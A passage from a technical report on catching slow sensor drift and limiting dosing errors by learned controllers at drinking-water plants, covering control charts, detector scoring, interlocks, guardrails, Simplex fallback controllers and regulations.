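Real differences are noisy, and the noise makes both alarms go off earlier. It helps the fixed chart more, because a single high point can cross the limit, and such a point becomes more likely as the drift grows. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) reports an average of 19.1 days for the fixed chart under this kind of steady drift. Knoth reproduces that result in *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*, a page of a statistics package's documentation. Another page, Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, lists 14.7 days for a CUSUM with a slightly higher threshold of 5.62. With noise, CUSUM is therefore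 four or five days faster than the fixed chart, compared with fifteen days faster without noise.

CUSUM's advantage depends on how fast the drift is. The next table gives the average number of days to an alarm, again assuming σ is 0.1 mg/L and one sample a day. The EWMA figures come from Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*.

| Drift (mg/L a day) | Fixed chart | CUSUM | EWMA |
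|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96 | 62 | 54 |
| 0.01 | 19.1 | 14.7 | 13.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The fixed chart and the EWMA in this table each average 465 samples between false alarms. The CUSUM detects drift in only one direction and averages about 1,730, so the comparison slightly understates its speed. Even so, it detects the slowest drift more than a month sooner. Operators who prefer a fixed chart can close much of the gap by also counting runs of moderately high points. A rule based on four points out of five, with wider limits to offset the extra false alarms, cuts the detection time from 19.1 days to 15.5.

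In the noise-free example, the analyser fails the US EPA's accuracy check for online analysers on day 14, a day before CUSUM's alarm. But the check's 15 per cent tolerance around 1.0 mg/L is only 1.5σ, so an accurate analyser would fail about one daily check in seven or eight. A plant with more precise hand tests would have fewer false failures. With hand tests this noisy, CUSUM detects the drift about as quickly as the EPA check and raises a false alarm roughly sixty times less often.

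Frequent sampling matters more than the choice of chart. If staff sample weekly, the bias grows by 0.7σ between samples, and either chart takes four or five samples to detect it. Detection therefore takes about a month, compared with 15 to 19 days with daily samples.

After an alarm, CUSUM also gives an estimate of the bias:

estimated bias = σ × (k + S ÷ N)

where N is the number of samples since S was last zero. On day 15, S is 5.5 and N is 10, which gives 0.105 mg/L. This is the average bias over the last ten days, and the current bias is already 0.15. Staff who subtracted the estimate from the analyser's reading would leave almost a third of the error in place, so they should take several fresh samples before recalibrating. (Automatic responses to an alarm are part of the next section.)

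### Baselines that absorb the drift

Many detectors keep updating their baseline because normal readings can change. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) describes a detector for electric motors. The differences between its predicted values and the measured values centred on zero until conditions changed, and then centred on −7. With its old baseline, the detector would have raised alarms constantly. Similar changes occurred at the Canadian waterworks that Janjua and colleagues studied, where readings shifted when operators cleaned the sensors, and the whole pattern of data changed whenever the plant reversed the flow to wash its filters. *Modeling and Physics-Enhanced Fault Detection in Wastewater Pump Stations* (2025) recommends continually updating alarm thresholds using operating data.

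A baseline that updates itself can also learn the fault. Suppose that the detector moves its baseline a tenth of the way towards each day's difference:

new baseline = old baseline + 0.1 × (today's difference − old baseline)

When the bias grows by 0.01 mg/L a day, a baseline that closes a tenth of the gap each day falls behind until the gap reaches 0.01 ÷ 0.1, or 0.1 mg/L. The baseline then rises as fast as the bias, so the gap stays constant.

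| Day | True bias (mg/L) | Baseline (mg/L) | Gap (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

By day 60 the detector treats a bias of 0.5 mg/L as normal, and the true residual could easily have halved. The gap between the readings and the detector's baseline stays well below the fixed chart's limit of 0.3 mg/L. Even with a gap of 1σ, noise takes an average of 44 samples to push a reading past that limit.

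CUSUM performs better, because a constant gap of 1σ still exceeds k. Without noise, its alarm comes on day 25 instead of day 15. But if the baseline moves a fifth of the way each day, the gap levels off at 0.05 mg/L, or 0.5σ, which equals k. The total then never grows, so CUSUM misses the drift however long it lasts.

In Klymenko's simulations, the software compares each reading with an estimate that follows the readings, and 15 of the simulated drifts never set off an alarm. This is because, at the published settings, the estimate closes about 4.4 per cent of the gap at each sample. The slowest drift in the test, 0.02σ per sample, therefore leaves a steady gap of about 0.46σ, just under the k of 0.5 that Klymenko used.

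Some detectors are designed to adapt to sensor errors. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for detecting contamination in simulated pipe networks by monitoring chlorine levels. The method treats a sensor offset as a change in normal conditions, not as an anomaly. This makes sense for contamination, since a sensor that reads 0.1 mg/L too high can still show a sudden drop. But if a dosing controller uses the same sensor, the offset is the fault that staff need to know about.

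The remedy is to compare readings with a reference that neither the controller nor the detector can alter. The plant can check the analyser against the hand test, with the normal difference fixed at zero, the hand test against a purchased solution of known chlorine concentration, and the pump against the weight of chemical delivered. It can also freeze a copy of its prediction model while the working copy continues to learn. The frozen copy will go out of date as the river changes, so a growing gap between the two copies' predictions is a reason to take samples, not proof of a fault. When a baseline needs to change, for example after the plant replaces an analyser, a named person can reset it using fresh grab samples.

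An independent reference can also lose its independence gradually. *Hybrid machine learning process improves operations in South Australian trial* (2020) describes software that the Australian operator TRILITY introduced in 2019 to recommend alum doses at ten plants along the Murray River. Before then, operators' doses often differed from the model's predictions. Afterwards the differences became smaller and less variable, and operators changed the dose 56 per cent more often. TRILITY takes this as a sign of trust in the tool, and the doses may well have improved. But because operators now see the prediction, a small gap between their dose and the model's is weak evidence that either is right. The two were never fully independent, since the model learned from the operators' past decisions. Operators also continued their regular jar tests, which would still provide a separate check if they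 ran them without seeing the model's prediction.

### Learned fault detectors on water systems

One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of sensor readings into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. Engineers train it on normal operation, so it reconstructs familiar combinations of readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, and a large reconstruction error serves as the warning. Other networks forecast the next reading and compare the forecast with the actual reading. Both designs output a difference, which CUSUM can add up like any other. Klymenko expects a learned forecast to improve the charts, but also to require training and to leave operators without reasons they can inspect.

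Few published results from working plants report both detection delay and false alarms. One of the more practical comes from the US potable-reuse project described earlier, which purifies wastewater with reverse-osmosis membranes. Intact membranes remove more than 99.999 per cent of pathogens, but the sensors that confirm this produce erroneous outliers. The project set out to use machine learning, but the method that the National Alliance for Water Innovation presented in August 2025 is a simple statistical one, the Shewhart sign chart. *Thinking Abnormally*, which examines data from two Californian reuse systems, explains that the chart records only whether each reading is above or below a chosen level. A huge outlier counts no more than a slight one, so the chart raises an alarm only when readings repeatedly fall on the wrong side.

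With a window of 12 hourly readings, the chart reduces false alarms and responds to true events within three hours, which is fast for a damaged membrane. It detects a slow decline only when the median falls below a level that engineers set, so the delay depends mainly on that level.

Klymenko's detector, which also uses classical statistics, shows how much performance can change between simulated and real data. The real data came from eight sensors on a laboratory rig that circulates water, where researchers created faults by adjusting valves and pumps.

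| Method and data | Faults detected | Median delay | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klymenko's detector, simulated data | 96.3% | 3 seconds | 0.22 |
| Klymenko's detector, simulated faults added to rig recordings | 80.8% | Not given | 3.6 |
| Klymenko's detector, real faults on the rig | 32 of 33 | 15 seconds | 46 |
| Rolling average, real faults on the rig | 33 of 33 | 35 seconds | 11 |

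The new detector raised 46 false alarms an hour on a small rig, or one every 78 seconds, and staff would soon ignore them. The rolling average, which only compares each reading with the mean and spread of the previous 300, found every fault with a quarter as many false alarms but took more than twice as long. Klymenko concludes that the new detector alarms too often for unattended use. Most of its false alarms on the rig followed real changes in the water's movement that nobody had labelled as faults, and a working plant produces many such changes. The rig's fault-free recording lasts just over two and a half hours, so these results don't show how well either method would detect a drift over weeks.

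Other software looks for changes in the data that go into a learned model. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five such detectors over simulated 30-day periods, using census data on incomes rather than water data. The population stability index, which compares how often values fall into each of several ranges now and in the training data, produced frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples. This problem would affect a waterworks that takes one grab sample a day, since that gives only 30 a month. A stricter threshold for each test reduced false alarms substantially but often made the detectors less sensitive, much as a higher h does for CUSUM.

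### How scoring can flatter a detector

Researchers usually score a fault detector by its F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged readings that belong to a real fault) and recall (the share of faulty readings that it flags). The best possible score is 1. Before calculating F1, many studies apply point adjustment, which means they count every reading in a fault as correctly flagged if the detector flags any of them.

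There is a reasonable argument for this approach. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), its proposers reasoned that one alarm is enough for an operator to examine the data and recognise the whole fault. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) calls the approach realistic for power stations, and probably for water-treatment plants, because it matters whether the detector found the fault, not how many readings it flagged.

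But random guessing also finds long faults. In a 10,000-minute record with one 600-minute fault, a detector that flags 1 per cent of minutes at random will flag about 6 minutes of the fault and 94 normal ones, for an F1 of 0.02. It has a 99.8 per cent chance of flagging at least one minute of the fault. If it does, point adjustment counts all 600 as correct, and the F1 rises to 0.93.

This also happens with real benchmarks such as SWaT and WADI, widely used recordings from a water-treatment and a water-distribution test-bed. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) recounts that Kim and colleagues got a higher adjusted F1 on both with random scores than any leading model did. To expose the same flaw, *Position* (2024) includes in its comparison a random detector that flags each moment with a probability of one half. A high adjusted F1 on these recordings is therefore no evidence that a detector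 would work at a plant.

Point adjustment is also a poor fit for slow drift because it ignores how late the detection comes. A detector that first flags a 60-day drift on day 59 gets full credit for all 60 days, even though people drank the water in the meantime. Ignoring the delay might be reasonable for a machine that an operator can stop before it breaks, but a dosing error affects people every day until someone finds it.

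Researchers have proposed several replacement scores. One gives credit only if the alarm comes within a set time of the fault's start, and another requires the detector to flag a minimum share of the fault. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested newer scores with random detectors on six benchmarks. None was easy to fool in a single run, but some were when Lyu reported only the best of several random attempts. Affiliation-F1 became unreliable with as few as three attempts, and a family of scores based on the ROC curve, which plots true alarms against false ones, became unreliable with about 9 to 11. Scores based on precision and recall mostly remained reliable. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how many versions of the detector it tried before choosing the result it advertises.

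*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) uses measures that fit slow drift better. It measures delay from the start of the fault to the first alarm, because that alarm sends someone to look at the sensor. An alarm counts as false if the sensor is healthy or the fault hasn't begun. Researchers then compare methods at the same rate of missed faults, so a detector can't improve its average delay by missing more of the difficult cases.

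A waterworks could apply these measures to its own records. It would take two years of differences between its analyser readings and grab-sample results, add an artificial drift of 0.01 mg/L a day from a randomly chosen date, and count the days until each method raised an alarm. Repeating this for a few hundred start dates would give an average delay under the plant's real noise, and running the methods on the unaltered records would give the false-alarm rate. The plant would first have to check that those records don't contain an undiscovered drift.

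## Dose limits, interlocks and fallback controllers

Operators can take hours or days to act on a drift alarm, so plants also have equipment and software that limit how far a wrong command can change the dose. Many of these limits are meant to stop large overdoses, and some do little against a slow dosing error.

The Ten States Standards, a design guide from the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board, give values for pumps, tanks and alarms. The values used here come from the 2012 edition, which includes a *Policy Statement on Automated/Unattended Operation of Surface Water Treatment Plants*. The Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* lists a 2022 edition as current, so some values may have changed.

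### Pumps and day tanks

A pump can't exceed its maximum output, whatever the controller commands. The Ten States Standards require chlorination equipment that can leave at least 2 mg/L of free chlorine after 30 minutes of contact, at the highest flow and highest expected chlorine demand. If the example plant's highest flow is 500,000 litres an hour and storms can raise its chlorine demand from 0.7 to 2.0 mg/L, it needs a pump that can dose 4.0 mg/L, or 13.3 litres an hour of fresh hypochlorite.

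If that pump stuck at full output on an ordinary day, the dose would rise from 1.7 to 4.0 mg/L and the residual from 1.0 to 3.3 mg/L. A pump able to deliver four times the normal dose would push the residual to 6.1 mg/L. Pump size limits the dose less tightly when less water is flowing. At a flow of 200,000 litres an hour, the smaller pump could deliver 10 mg/L.

The *Minnesota Administrative Rules* require each feeder to be designed to start at between 30 and 70 per cent of its range. If the undiluted chemical is too strong for that, the plant must dilute it. A feeder's maximum rate is therefore between 1.4 and 3.3 times its starting rate, which caps the overdose from a stuck pump.

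Limiting a pump's size does not prevent underdosing, because any pump can run slower. A plant could get some protection by splitting the dose between two pumps. The first might run in proportion to the water flow and always supply 1.3 mg/L of chlorine. The learned controller would control only the second, which would add between 0 and 0.8 mg/L. In the 60-day example, the analyser's drift would lead the controller to cut the second pump's dose to zero by day 40. The total dose would then stay at 1.3 mg/L and CT at 18, above the minimum of 15.

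The fault would also become visible, because the controller could not cut the dose any further to hold the reading at its setpoint. By day 60 the display would show 1.2 mg/L instead of 1.0. However, staff would have to raise the first pump's dose whenever a storm increased chlorine demand by more than the second pump could cover.

Many plants have a small tank, called a day tank, between the bulk store and the pump. It limits how much chemical a fault can release. The Ten States Standards recommend that it hold no more than 30 hours' supply, while the State of Minnesota (2014) requires enough for at least one day. For the example plant, 30 hours' supply at the normal feed rate is 170 litres, which a stuck pump would deliver in about 13 hours. The State of Louisiana's fluoride rule, *La. Admin. Code tit. 48 § V-1307*, bases the 30 hours on the maximum feed rate instead, so the tank could hold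 400 litres.

An empty fluoride tank does little harm. An empty chlorine tank leaves the water without disinfectant, so it needs a low-level alarm.

The Ten States Standards also prohibit automatic filling of day tanks unless the regulator allows it. The Arkansas Department of Health recommends a manually controlled transfer pump for fluoride, to reduce the risk of overfeeding and spills. Manual filling also lets staff do the stock check described earlier every day. In the 60-day example, daily use falls from 136 to 88 litres. Staff could notice this if they record the volume used and divide it by the volume of water treated.

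That calculation depends on the daily totals for water and chemical, which Louisiana requires to be accurate to within 5 per cent. If one total read 5 per cent high and the other 5 per cent low, the calculated dose would be about 10 per cent out. An error that size could mask a 5 per cent underdose, though a 15 per cent one should still show up. Illinois General Assembly's *Title 35* also requires calibration tubes or mass flow monitors, which let staff measure what a pump actually delivers. With a tube, the operator times how long the pump takes to draw down a marked volume.

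Some equipment, such as a calcite contactor, limits its own dose. The contactor is a bed of crushed limestone that makes the water flowing through it less corrosive. Water dissolves calcite more slowly as it approaches saturation, so no command can cause a large overdose. The bed can still underdose as it slowly wears away. Colorado's *Design Criteria for Potable Water Systems* (2022) sets a minimum depth of 24 inches and a minimum contact time of 5 minutes, and requires larger beds to have a way to maintain or measure the depth.

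None of these limits helps when a chemical bypasses the pump, as it did at Lowermoor. Marsh recommends labels, a different lock and key for each delivery point, and supervised deliveries.

### Interlocks and automatic shutdown

An interlock cuts power to the dosing pump when the flow stops, whatever the controller commands, so that a steady feed can't build up a very high dose in still water.

The State of California's *Fluoridation System* allows fluoride dosing only when the equipment detects a flow of water, and requires a second flow-based device at systems with fewer than 200 connections. Louisiana has the same two requirements. The Illinois General Assembly specifies flow past the point where the fluoride enters, which matters if water can flow elsewhere in the plant while the water in that pipe is still.

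The interlock has to detect water flow, not just a running motor, because a motor can keep running when a valve is closed or a coupling is broken. The State of Connecticut doesn't accept wiring the dosing pump to the well pump's motor starter as the only safeguard, and suggests a flow switch in series with the dosing pump.

In May 1992, a fluoride overfeed in Hooper Bay, a mainly Native Alaskan village, made an estimated 296 people ill, and one person died. According to the Indian Health Service, many tribal water systems then stopped fluoridating their water.

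Chemical can keep flowing after the pump stops, because the tank can siphon through the idle pump. The Ten States Standards therefore call for at least two anti-siphon devices on common types of fluoride feeder. Interlocks also fail when they are not connected, as happened with the flow switch at North Pine. Even a connected flow interlock does not stop a slow dosing error, because the water keeps flowing normally.

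Plants that rely on chlorine to disinfect their source water need continuous analysers and equipment that shuts the plant down when the chlorine residual is too low, unless the regulator approves an alternative. This works well when a chlorine pump fails. But a shutdown that uses the controller's own analyser, like the low-chlorine alarm, would never trip in the 60-day example.

A separate analyser with a trip point of 0.5 mg/L would shut down the plant on day 50, just as CT reached the minimum. The shutdown would prevent the worst of the error, but only after the residual had halved. An alarm triggered by a 0.15 mg/L disagreement between the two analysers would sound on day 15.

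The position of the second analyser affects how much bad water gets out. An analyser at the outlet of the contact tank measures the water as it leaves. One at the inlet could give half an hour's warning, enough to close a valve or divert the water to waste, but it would measure the water before the chlorine had finished reacting.

For plants that run unattended, the policy statement requires automatic shutdown on every major alarm and forbids automatic restart. A certified operator must visit daily and be on standby at all other times. The *Wisconsin Administrative Code* also requires daily visits, along with a manual override and battery backup for the controls. Oregon's *SCADA alarms for treatment plants* covers whether plants without round-the-clock staff have alarms for high turbidity (cloudiness) in filtered water and for high and low chlorine. It treats a missing high-turbidity alarm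 on the combined filtered water as a significant deficiency.

Treated-water storage makes a shutdown practical. The Ten States Standards set minimum storage at one average day's consumption for systems that don't supply fire hydrants. The example plant produces 12 million litres a day, so a 12-million-litre store that is half full gives staff 12 hours to take samples and make repairs.

The water in the store also needs enough contact time with chlorine. If the contact tank also serves as the store and its level falls by half, a contact time of 30 minutes drops to 15, and a residual of 0.8 mg/L gives a CT of only 12 mg·min/L. For this reason, the policy statement requires enough storage to meet both demand and CT during a shutdown.

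Storage helps much less with slow errors. By the time anyone discovers one, the store contains water with the same error.

### A safe state for each chemical

Switching off a dosing pump after a fault, as engineers often design machines to do, can be the wrong choice because water may keep flowing to customers without the chemical that makes it safe. Each chemical needs its own safe state, the condition the equipment moves to after a fault.

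| Chemical | If dosing stops while water flows | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoride | Teeth lose some protection if it continues for a long time | Stop dosing and keep supplying water |
| Disinfectant | Live germs reach customers once the water already treated has gone | Start a standby pump at a fixed dose, or stop the water |
| Coagulant | Particles and *Cryptosporidium* can pass the filters within hours | Hold the last dose that a jar test confirmed, or stop the water |
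| Alkali or corrosion inhibitor | The water may begin to dissolve lead and copper | Hold the last confirmed dose, but stop both alkali and water if the pH is far too high |

The Ten States Standards require different safeguards for different processes. Chlorination, coagulation and other essential processes must have standby equipment with enough capacity to replace the largest unit. Fluoride feed must have secondary controls against overfeeding. Where ultraviolet light disinfects the water, the shut-down valves must close when the lamps lose power, so that undisinfected water does not pass through.

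If the learned controller's computer crashes, the electrical signal that sets the pump's speed may drop to zero, which stops chlorination. The signal may also stay at its last value, and the dose may then look normal for days while the river changes. One remedy is for the controller to send a counter that increases with every command. When the counter stops, the programmable logic controller switches that chemical to its safe state and alerts the operator.

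Holding the last dose is safe only if that dose was right. After a slow underdose, the last dose commanded is too low, so the equipment needs to fall back on a stored dose that staff have confirmed by hand.

### Guardrails and cumulative limits

A common guardrail keeps the dose within a set percentage of a reference dose. With a reference of 20 mg/L of coagulant and a limit of plus or minus 20 per cent, the controller can choose any dose from 16 to 24 mg/L. The limit would prevent it from halving the dose but not from staying at 17 mg/L indefinitely, an underdose of 15 per cent.

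Narrowing the guardrail to 5 per cent would catch that error. It would also stop the controller from responding to a storm. A cumulative limit allows a large deviation for a short time and a small one for longer. For example, the software could average the dose's deviation from the reference over the past seven days and trip when the average reaches 5 per cent. If the deviation jumps from zero to 15 per cent and stays there, the average after t days is

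15 × t ÷ 7 per cent

which reaches 5 per cent after 2.3 days.

| Lasting deviation | Guardrail of ±20% | Seven-day mean limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Never trips | Never trips |
| 6% | Never trips | 5.8 days |
| 10% | Never trips | 3.5 days |
| 15% | Never trips | 2.3 days |

Like CUSUM, the limit adds up small differences, but it uses the dose and needs no grab samples. In the 60-day example, with 1.7 mg/L as the reference, it would trip on day 12, when the true residual was 0.88 mg/L. The 20 per cent guardrail would hold the dose at 1.36 mg/L from day 34. The true residual would then be 0.66 mg/L and CT about 20, so even this wide guardrail would keep disinfection above the minimum, as long as the chlorine demand didn't rise.

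The limit would also trip falsely when the water really has changed. Five per cent of 1.7 mg/L is 0.085 mg/L, so a lasting change of 12 per cent in the chlorine demand would trip it. The chlorine demand of many rivers probably changes by more than that between seasons.

Ordinary variation causes false trips too. If the correct dose varies by 4 per cent (one standard deviation) from day to day, and each day is independent, the seven-day mean will exceed the limit on about one day in three years. If the dose varies by 6 per cent, the mean will exceed it on about ten days a year. A real plant would exceed it more often, because bad weather can affect the correct dose for several days in a row.

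The right response to a trip depends on the chemical and the direction of the drift. For coagulant, the trip should call for a jar test. If a storm means the water needs 15 per cent more coagulant and the controller correctly supplies it, forcing the dose back to the reference after 2.3 days would leave the plant underdosing by 13 per cent in the middle of the storm. For chlorine, the software could restore the reference dose at once when the dose has drifted low, since a small temporary overdose is the lesser risk. When the dose has drifted high, the software should leave it unchanged until someone has taken a grab sample.

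The choice of reference matters as much as the percentage. A reference based on the controller's own recent doses would shift along with a slow error, like the self-updating baselines described earlier. Staff can instead set the reference from blind jar tests and adjust it each season.

Even then, a limit on deviations can't detect a dose that should have changed and didn't. In the wildfire example, with the model's usual 30.6 mg/L as the reference, the faulty model would never trip either limit. A better model that raised the dose to the necessary 36.6 mg/L would trip the cumulative limit within two days.

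Limits can also apply to the water rather than the dose. Colorado requires equipment that can keep the pH of water entering the supply within a range of 0.4 units. Such a limit covers errors in the water's chemistry as well as in the dose. However, a probe that reads 0.4 too high, as in the earlier pH example, would hide an error as large as the whole range.

Colorado also requires designers to address any rise in the ratio of chloride to sulphate, the suspected problem in Greenville and Durham. A plant that uses ferric chloride could calculate this ratio for each proposed dose and set a separate limit on the ratio, because a percentage guardrail on the coagulant doesn't control it by itself.

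### How a fallback controller takes over

A guardrail restricts the learned controller but leaves it in charge, whereas a fallback controller replaces it. The standard fallback design is the Simplex architecture, which was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it as software for high-assurance process control. Runtime assurance is the broader term for methods that check a system while it runs.

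Simplex has a learned controller, a simpler controller and a monitor. The learned controller normally sets the dose. If the monitor finds that the learned controller's next action could lead to an unsafe state, it hands control to the simpler one. Engineers verify the monitor and the simpler controller beforehand, so they don't have to prove that the learned controller is always right. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on Simplex because neither testing nor verification can guarantee that a learning system will meet only the situations its designers foresaw.

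The main controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) includes human pilots as main controllers. Its example of a backup is an aircraft system that takes over and performs a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. At a waterworks, the monitor that checks the AI's doses could also check doses that operators enter by hand.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives a rule for switching from the learned controller to the fallback controller. At each step, the monitor computes what would happen if the learned controller acted for one more interval and the fallback controller took over from then on. If the system could enter an unsafe state before or after the handover, the monitor switches to the fallback controller immediately.

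For chlorine the rule becomes fairly simple. Once water has passed the dosing point, no later dose can correct it, so each five-minute batch has to be acceptable on its own. To leave a residual of 0.5 mg/L, which gives a CT of 15 after 30 minutes, the proposed dose must satisfy

dose − highest plausible chlorine demand ≥ 0.5 mg/L

If the highest plausible demand is 0.9 mg/L, the dose must be at least 1.4 mg/L. In the 60-day example, the dose falls to that level on day 30, when the true residual is 0.7 mg/L and CT is 21. The fallback controller then takes over, 20 days before CT would have reached the minimum.

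That margin depends on the estimate of demand. If the engineers chose 1.2 mg/L to be cautious, the minimum dose would be 1.7 mg/L, and the slightest reduction would trigger the fallback, so the plant would hardly ever use its learned controller. The estimate also has to come from the raw water and past hand tests. If the monitor calculated demand from the dose and the drifting analyser's reading, it would accept lower and lower doses.

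Coagulation is harder because of dead time. If settled turbidity is rising by 0.05 NTU an hour and a correction takes three hours to show, turbidity will rise another 0.15 NTU after the monitor switches to the fallback controller. The monitor must therefore switch at least 0.15 NTU below the limit, or predict the turbidity from the quality of the incoming water.

The fallback controller should also use different measurements from the learned one. An ordinary feedback loop, though simple and well tested, would settle on the same wrong dose if it used the same drifting analyser. A better choice is to dose in proportion to flow, at a rate staff have confirmed by hand. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the general point that duplicate equipment can still have shared faults, and that using different algorithms or sensor types reduces them.

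The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, it guarantees safety only if the monitor and the fallback work correctly in every control cycle. At a waterworks, both could run on the programmable logic controller, so they would keep working if the learned controller's computer crashed.

### Switching over and switching back

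A sudden handover can cause trouble of its own. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) mentions pacemakers, which are sensitive to tiny changes in control, and proposes blending the two controllers:

dose = w × learned controller's dose + (1 − w) × fallback dose

In the classic design, w, the weight on the learned controller's dose, switches straight from 1 to 0. Lowering it gradually would suit coagulant, because a large jump in the dose also changes the pH. But blending the two controllers' doses keeps part of the learned controller's error. If the learned controller sets chlorine at 1.1 mg/L and the fallback sets it at 1.7 mg/L, an even blend gives 1.4 mg/L. An immediate switch is safer when the learned controller is underdosing disinfectant.

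Researchers differ on how a learned controller should regain control after a simple controller has taken over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lets the monitor switch back to the learned controller once the system is safe and stable. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, write that in the traditional approach the simple controller keeps control permanently. Their version retrains the learned controller after an unsafe action and can then return control to it.

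Automatically returning control to the learned controller would be a poor choice after sensor drift. Suppose the fallback raises the chlorine dose to 1.7 mg/L on day 30. The water is safe and the readings are steady, so the monitor returns control. The learned controller receives a residual reading of 1.3 mg/L, above its setpoint, and cuts the dose again. The plant could alternate between the two controllers for weeks. Retraining wouldn't help if the training data came from the same analyser.

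The policy statement's ban on automatic restart after a major alarm is a good model for returning control to the learned controller. A person first finds and repairs the fault and confirms the repair with a grab sample. The learned controller then calculates doses for a few days without applying them, and staff compare those doses with the fallback controller's before handing control back.

Most of these researchers' tests are far from water treatment. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance proof of the fallback controller with checks during operation. In one case study, neural network controllers provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although they occasionally gave unsafe commands. An aircraft's movements are much easier to predict than a river's chlorine demand, so the result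 may not carry over to water treatment.

Phan and colleagues demonstrated their design on a robotic rover and an artificial pancreas, which adjusts a patient's insulin. The artificial pancreas is the closest case to chemical dosing because insulin also acts after a delay and a wrong dose can harm someone. But too much insulin is more immediately dangerous than too little, so the safe response is often to reduce the dose, whereas for chlorine it is usually to keep dosing.

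A fallback controller also adds equipment to maintain. The *Utah Administrative Code* requires a manual override for any automatic controls and warns that highly sophisticated automation may be more than a plant's operator can maintain. For a small plant, a stored dose and a selector switch may be the better fallback.

### Why layers must be independent

Engineers estimate the value of several safeguards by multiplying probabilities. Suppose that a controller develops a dangerous fault once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Two protective layers, such as a low-chlorine shutdown and a fallback controller, each fail to respond one time in ten. The expected number of unprotected faults is

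0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year

or one in a thousand years. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently of each other and of the original fault. (Functional-safety standards set formal rules for such claims.)

If both layers depend on the controller's own analyser, the second gets no credit, because whatever makes the first fail is likely to make the second fail too. The figure is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 a year. It is higher still if the fault is drift in the analyser itself, because neither layer responds to drift in an analyser they both rely on, so every such fault gets past them.

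Suppose that half of the 0.1 faults a year start in the analyser and that the layers work independently for the other half. The next table compares this arrangement with one in which one layer uses a separate analyser.

| Arrangement | Analyser faults that get through | Other faults that get through | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers use the controller's analyser | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0505 |
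| One layer uses a separate analyser | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0055 |

The separate analyser reduces the total by about nine-tenths. Adding a third layer that also used the controller's analyser would make almost no difference. Across 43 plants, the number in K-water's programme, there would be about two unprotected faults a year with a shared analyser and about one every four years with a separate analyser. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

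The one-in-ten failure rate also depends on testing. When a layer's faults stay hidden until someone tests it, its average chance of failing when needed is roughly

failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

If a shutdown system breaks once every five years on average and is tested yearly, the chance that it is broken when it is needed is 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.1. Weekly testing lowers that chance to about 0.002. The policy statement calls for weekly checks of the communication and control system, and for challenge tests as part of normal maintenance.

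A useful challenge test covers the whole chain from analyser to shutdown. Staff could run water with too little chlorine through the analyser and confirm that the plant shuts down. If they only press a button that simulates the alarm, they will not find out whether the analyser has drifted.

### Which errors each design stops

| Design | Large error | Slow underdose | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
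| Correctly sized pump | Limits an overdose | No effect | No measurement |
| Day tank | Limits the total released | Shows it if staff record daily use | Tank level and water flow |
| Fixed-ratio base pump | No effect on an overdose | Limits it | Water flow and chemical strength |
| Flow interlock | Stops dosing into still water | No effect | Flow switch |
| Shutdown using the controller's analyser | Stops a failed chlorine pump | Misses it if the analyser has drifted | Controller's analyser |
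| Shutdown using a separate analyser | Stops it | Stops it once the residual is too low | Separate analyser |
| ±20% guardrail | Limits a wrong command | Allows up to 20% | A correct reference dose |
| Seven-day limit of 5% | Too slow | Catches most errors above 5% | A correct reference dose |
| Fallback controller | Takes over | Takes over if the monitor can detect it | The monitor's own measurements |

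The guardrail and the seven-day limit act on the commanded dose, so they also can't detect a pump that delivers less than its setting or a chemical that has lost strength. Detecting those faults requires a calibration tube, a record of the day tank's level and a test of the chemical's strength.

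## Rules and official guidance for AI in water treatment

Some of the safeguards described so far are legally required in some places, and plants can choose whether to adopt the rest. Drinking-water law mostly regulates the water and the people in charge of it, so it applies in the same way whether an operator or a learned controller sets the dose. Rules written for AI are newer. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will apply to some software used in water supply. The main international guidance is voluntary.

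### What drinking-water law already requires

US federal rules require plants that treat surface water to keep a disinfectant residual of at least 0.2 mg/L in the water entering the pipes. The residual may fall below that level for no more than four hours. Systems serving more than 3,300 people must measure it continuously. Most filtration plants must measure turbidity every four hours, and 95 per cent of each month's readings must be 0.3 NTU or lower. Plants must also have qualified operators who meet the state's requirements. Some states set conditions for unattended plants. Wisconsin, for example, requires daily visits.

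In the 60-day example, the true residual falls from 1.0 to 0.4 mg/L, which is still twice the federal minimum, so even a perfect analyser would record no breach of that limit. Plants must also achieve a required reduction in germs, which depends partly on CT, but a plant that calculates CT from the drifting analyser will get the same acceptable result every day. The earliest legal check on this error applies to the analyser itself. From day 14 onward, it would fail its comparison with a grab sample under the EPA method for online analysers.

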